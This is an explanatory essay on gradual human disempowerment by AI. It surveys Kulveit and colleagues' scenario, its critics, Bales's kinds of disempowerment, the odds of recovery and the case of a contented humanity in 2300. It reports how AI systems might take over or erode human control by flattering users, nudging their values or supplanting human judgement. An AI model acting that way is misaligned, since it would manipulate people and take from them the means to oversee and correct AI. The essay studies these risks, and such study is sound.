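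Even if honest assistants were available, people might not choose them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presents the strongest opposing case it can, in which customers prefer assistants that flatter them and companies stop offering ones that are candid about awkward subjects. The paper describes this case as more convincing than expected but still unlikely, because companies need AI to be accurate wherever someone can check the answer, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects.

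### Rival systems

Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be the same everywhere. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government controls its companies and public debate more tightly. Different institutions should lead to different outcomes, and people in one region could learn from another's mistakes.

This makes it less likely that a single view would take over the world. But Kulveit and colleagues see competition as a cause of the problem. A country that keeps people in charge of slow decisions may fall behind one that doesn't, and then face pressure to copy it. Sharma and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage, in which people first compete with teams of humans and AI. Those teams could win by working faster, even if their output didn't reflect their human members' values, and more of the economy and culture would then drift away from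 what people value. The people in all of these teams could lose influence even if the teams disagreed with one another.

Whether competition has this effect depends on how easily the leaders can cooperate. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a few governments and companies would control the most advanced AI and would have strong reasons to avoid losing power. They would deal with each other repeatedly, so each could punish the others for breaking an agreement, and AI could help them negotiate. But a serious difficulty, which the paper includes in its opposing case, is that a country might need to inspect the code and training data of a rival's AI before trusting it. The rival may refuse because an inspection could reveal its secrets.

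### Why recovery might be impossible

Kulveit and colleagues say in their summary that the disempowerment "would be global and permanent". Elsewhere they say more cautiously that it could leave humanity unable to recover. They argue that recovery would be hard because people would have less money, less ability to revolt and less understanding of what had gone wrong. But they don't show that these obstacles would last forever, and they think people can still prevent the outcome.

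Over long periods, it matters whether recovery is hard or impossible. If humanity lost its influence but had a 5% chance of regaining it each decade, the chance of at least one recovery in a thousand years would be $1-0.95^{100}$, or more than 99%. But if the chance started at 5% and halved every decade, as people forgot what they had lost and AI systems became more entrenched, the chance of ever recovering would be just under 10%. To argue that the loss would be permanent, one therefore has to show that recovery keeps getting harder, not only that it is unlikely at first.

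Economic history offers some support for the idea that choices can become hard to reverse. Jedlička describes how laws, habits and earlier investments can lock a society into one technology, as happened with the width of railway tracks. But lock-in can end when people agree to change. In 1886, railway workers in the American South converted more than 11,000 miles of track to a new gauge in about two days. This was possible because the people involved understood the problem and controlled the railways. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would lose both that kind of understanding and that kind of control.

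*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic way to restore it. An isolated community, a library or a later generation of more honest AI systems might each make recovery possible. Kulveit and colleagues' argument makes a permanent loss conceivable, but it doesn't rule out these means of recovery.

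### Power over people and power to act

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, helps to say what people would lose. One party has power over another if it can get the other to do things she wouldn't otherwise do. Power to act is the capacity to do a broad range of things, above all to build a good life. Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment:

| Kind | What it means | Example |
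|---|---|---|
| Domination | Someone has illegitimate power over you | A company can make Hanna vote as it likes through her assistant |
| Incapacitation | You lose the capacity to build a good life | Hanna can't make plans or friends without the assistant |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity loses influence over civilisation's direction | Hanna and everyone else can vote, but it changes nothing |

Having power over someone doesn't always mean dominating them. Bales mentions a basketball coach who decides how the players train, with their consent and for their benefit. By that standard, an assistant wouldn't dominate Hanna if it pushed her to practise her Portuguese because she had asked it to.

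AI can also gain the power to act without taking it from people. A system that writes a million songs doesn't stop Hanna from singing, and one that cures a disease lets her do more. Relative disempowerment could therefore disenfranchise people considerably without incapacitating them, while absolute disempowerment would normally do both.

AI influence on thought doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Suppose people vote and their votes count, but AI systems have shaped what they want. In a footnote that draws on Lukes, Bales says this isn't disenfranchisement but raises similar issues. If the influence were illegitimate, it would be domination, though the people under it might never feel controlled.

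Bales wrote about AI systems seizing power and deliberately left out the gradual route. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) nevertheless puts Bales's account alongside that of Kulveit and colleagues, because both describe ways people could lose control over what matters to them.

### Other views of the danger

Catalin Mitelut, Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew think people could lose agency even without the competition that drives Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, and without any AI seeking power. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, they simulated an AI whose small nudges left a person with one choice. The results were similar when they fixed the AI's knowledge of the person's original values. They think people might not notice the loss because they evolved to rely on the feeling of being in control, which usually matched their actual control. An AI could reduce that control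 without changing the feeling.

The proposed remedy is to make AI systems calculate effects on agency separately from other benefits. For example, suppose an assistant can recommend a job worth 10 to Hanna that rules out two other careers, or a job worth 7 that rules out none. With a penalty of 3 for each career lost, the first job scores 4, so the assistant recommends the second. The penalty would have to be limited, because almost every choice rules out some options, and an AI that never allowed a loss could hardly recommend anything.

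They also want AI systems, instead of people, to judge whether an AI's actions are safe, since people may not notice their own loss of agency. This follows from their argument, but if the AI's idea of agency is wrong, people will have given up one of their main ways of finding out.

The philosopher Nir Eisikovits argues that humanity would survive the loss, but with a seriously poorer way of life. His 2023 Scientific American essay, *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, warns that people who let algorithms decide for them will get worse at making decisions, have fewer chance discoveries and lose practice in critical thinking. He calls the danger existential in a philosophical sense because it affects abilities that people consider essential to being human.

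Part of Eisikovits's case against catastrophe is out of date. He wrote that AI was far from being able to plan a complicated scheme, whereas AI agents now carry out long tasks. But his view of the harm to judgement doesn't depend on that claim. He largely agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that people could lose important abilities, though they differ over how far the loss would go and whether people could undo it. He ends with T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper, and Nick Bostrom used "whimper" in 2002 for existential risks that unfold slowly. A slow loss can therefore be existential in Bostrom's sense as well as Eisikovits's, if it is drastic and permanent.

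Others accept that gradual disempowerment is possible but think direct loss of control or misuse deserves priority. Mowshowitz considers it a major part of the problem, but expects that other failures could come earlier, faster and more dramatically. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that the convincing versions of the scenario depend on one of two more familiar dangers, either AI systems that don't do what people want or a small group taking most of the power. It guesses, without data, that everyone losing power even though AI does what people want is about a tenth as likely as either of those. Kulveit and colleagues quote a very different estimate, also not based on data, from the researcher Andrew Critch, who puts the chance of humanity gradually ceding control in a way that leads to extinction at 50%.

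The disagreement is partly about what "well-behaved" means. Kulveit, who appears to have written the reply, argues that people could still lose power if AI did what its developers wanted and settled conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. If a government's AI systems served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving decisions they no longer controlled. If the systems served the president personally, the result could be a dictatorship. In the critique, dictatorship is a familiar danger. The difference between the two outcomes may be small for ordinary citizens, but a ruling group that could still think for itself might change course.

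The critique also argues that people can postpone much of the work on gradual disempowerment because they will understand it better as it develops, whereas an AI takeover might leave no time to respond. That is a good reason to work on takeover first, but the case for waiting is weaker if people might lose the abilities they would need to respond to disempowerment. Some precautions also require few resources, such as Kulveit and colleagues' proposal to track how much widely read or watched content AI produces and how deep people's relationships with AI become.

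### A contented humanity

Suppose that in the year 2300, ten billion people are healthy, safe and fond of their AI companions. They write, vote and argue, but for a century nobody has held an aim or opinion that an AI system didn't suggest. They like their lives and don't want anything to change.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) allows that the inhabitants of a dystopia from which humanity can't recover may want it. On that view, people in 2300 could be living through an existential catastrophe without knowing it. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) starts by assuming that losing autonomy is an existential threat and that no reward can adequately make up for it. Anyone who thinks only happiness matters will reject that assumption.

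Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) offers a reason to accept something like it. Nozick imagines a machine that would give you any experience you liked while you floated in a tank. He thinks most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. But in "If you like it, does it matter if it's real?" (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and many preferred to stay. Attachment to the familiar may explain part of Nozick's intuition, and it would also affect how the people of 2300 judged their own lives.

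Even someone who cares only about happiness might call 2300 a catastrophe if people had permanently given up a much happier future. Someone who values autonomy needn't think every life in 2300 is bad. A medieval villager could live well with almost no influence on the direction of civilisation. But villagers could form their own grievances and hopes, and their descendants could act on them.

Whether the loss is catastrophic also depends on what the AI systems do with the rest of the world. Bales quotes a definition by Bostrom that covers the potential of all intelligent life originating on Earth, not just humans. In one of Bales's examples, humanity flourishes on its own planet while AI systems build a civilisation across the galaxy. It would be odd to say that nearly all potential had been lost if that civilisation were full of worthwhile lives, but humanity's contentment would make up for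 very little if the AI systems spent the galaxy's resources on something worthless.

Another argument doesn't assume that autonomy is valuable for its own sake. People have often been content with terrible practices. Slavery was widely accepted for centuries, and abolishing it took people who objected to it. If the society of 2300 is making a similar mistake, perhaps in how it treats animals or the AI systems themselves, nobody in it will discover the mistake independently.

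*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies in effect that AI might discover it instead. People are often selfish and closed-minded, and a well-designed AI could be wiser and kinder, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. If the AI were that good, the people of 2300 might have lost their independence without losing most of humanity's potential. But they would have no independent way to check, because they would be equally content whether the AI was correcting their moral errors or entrenching them.
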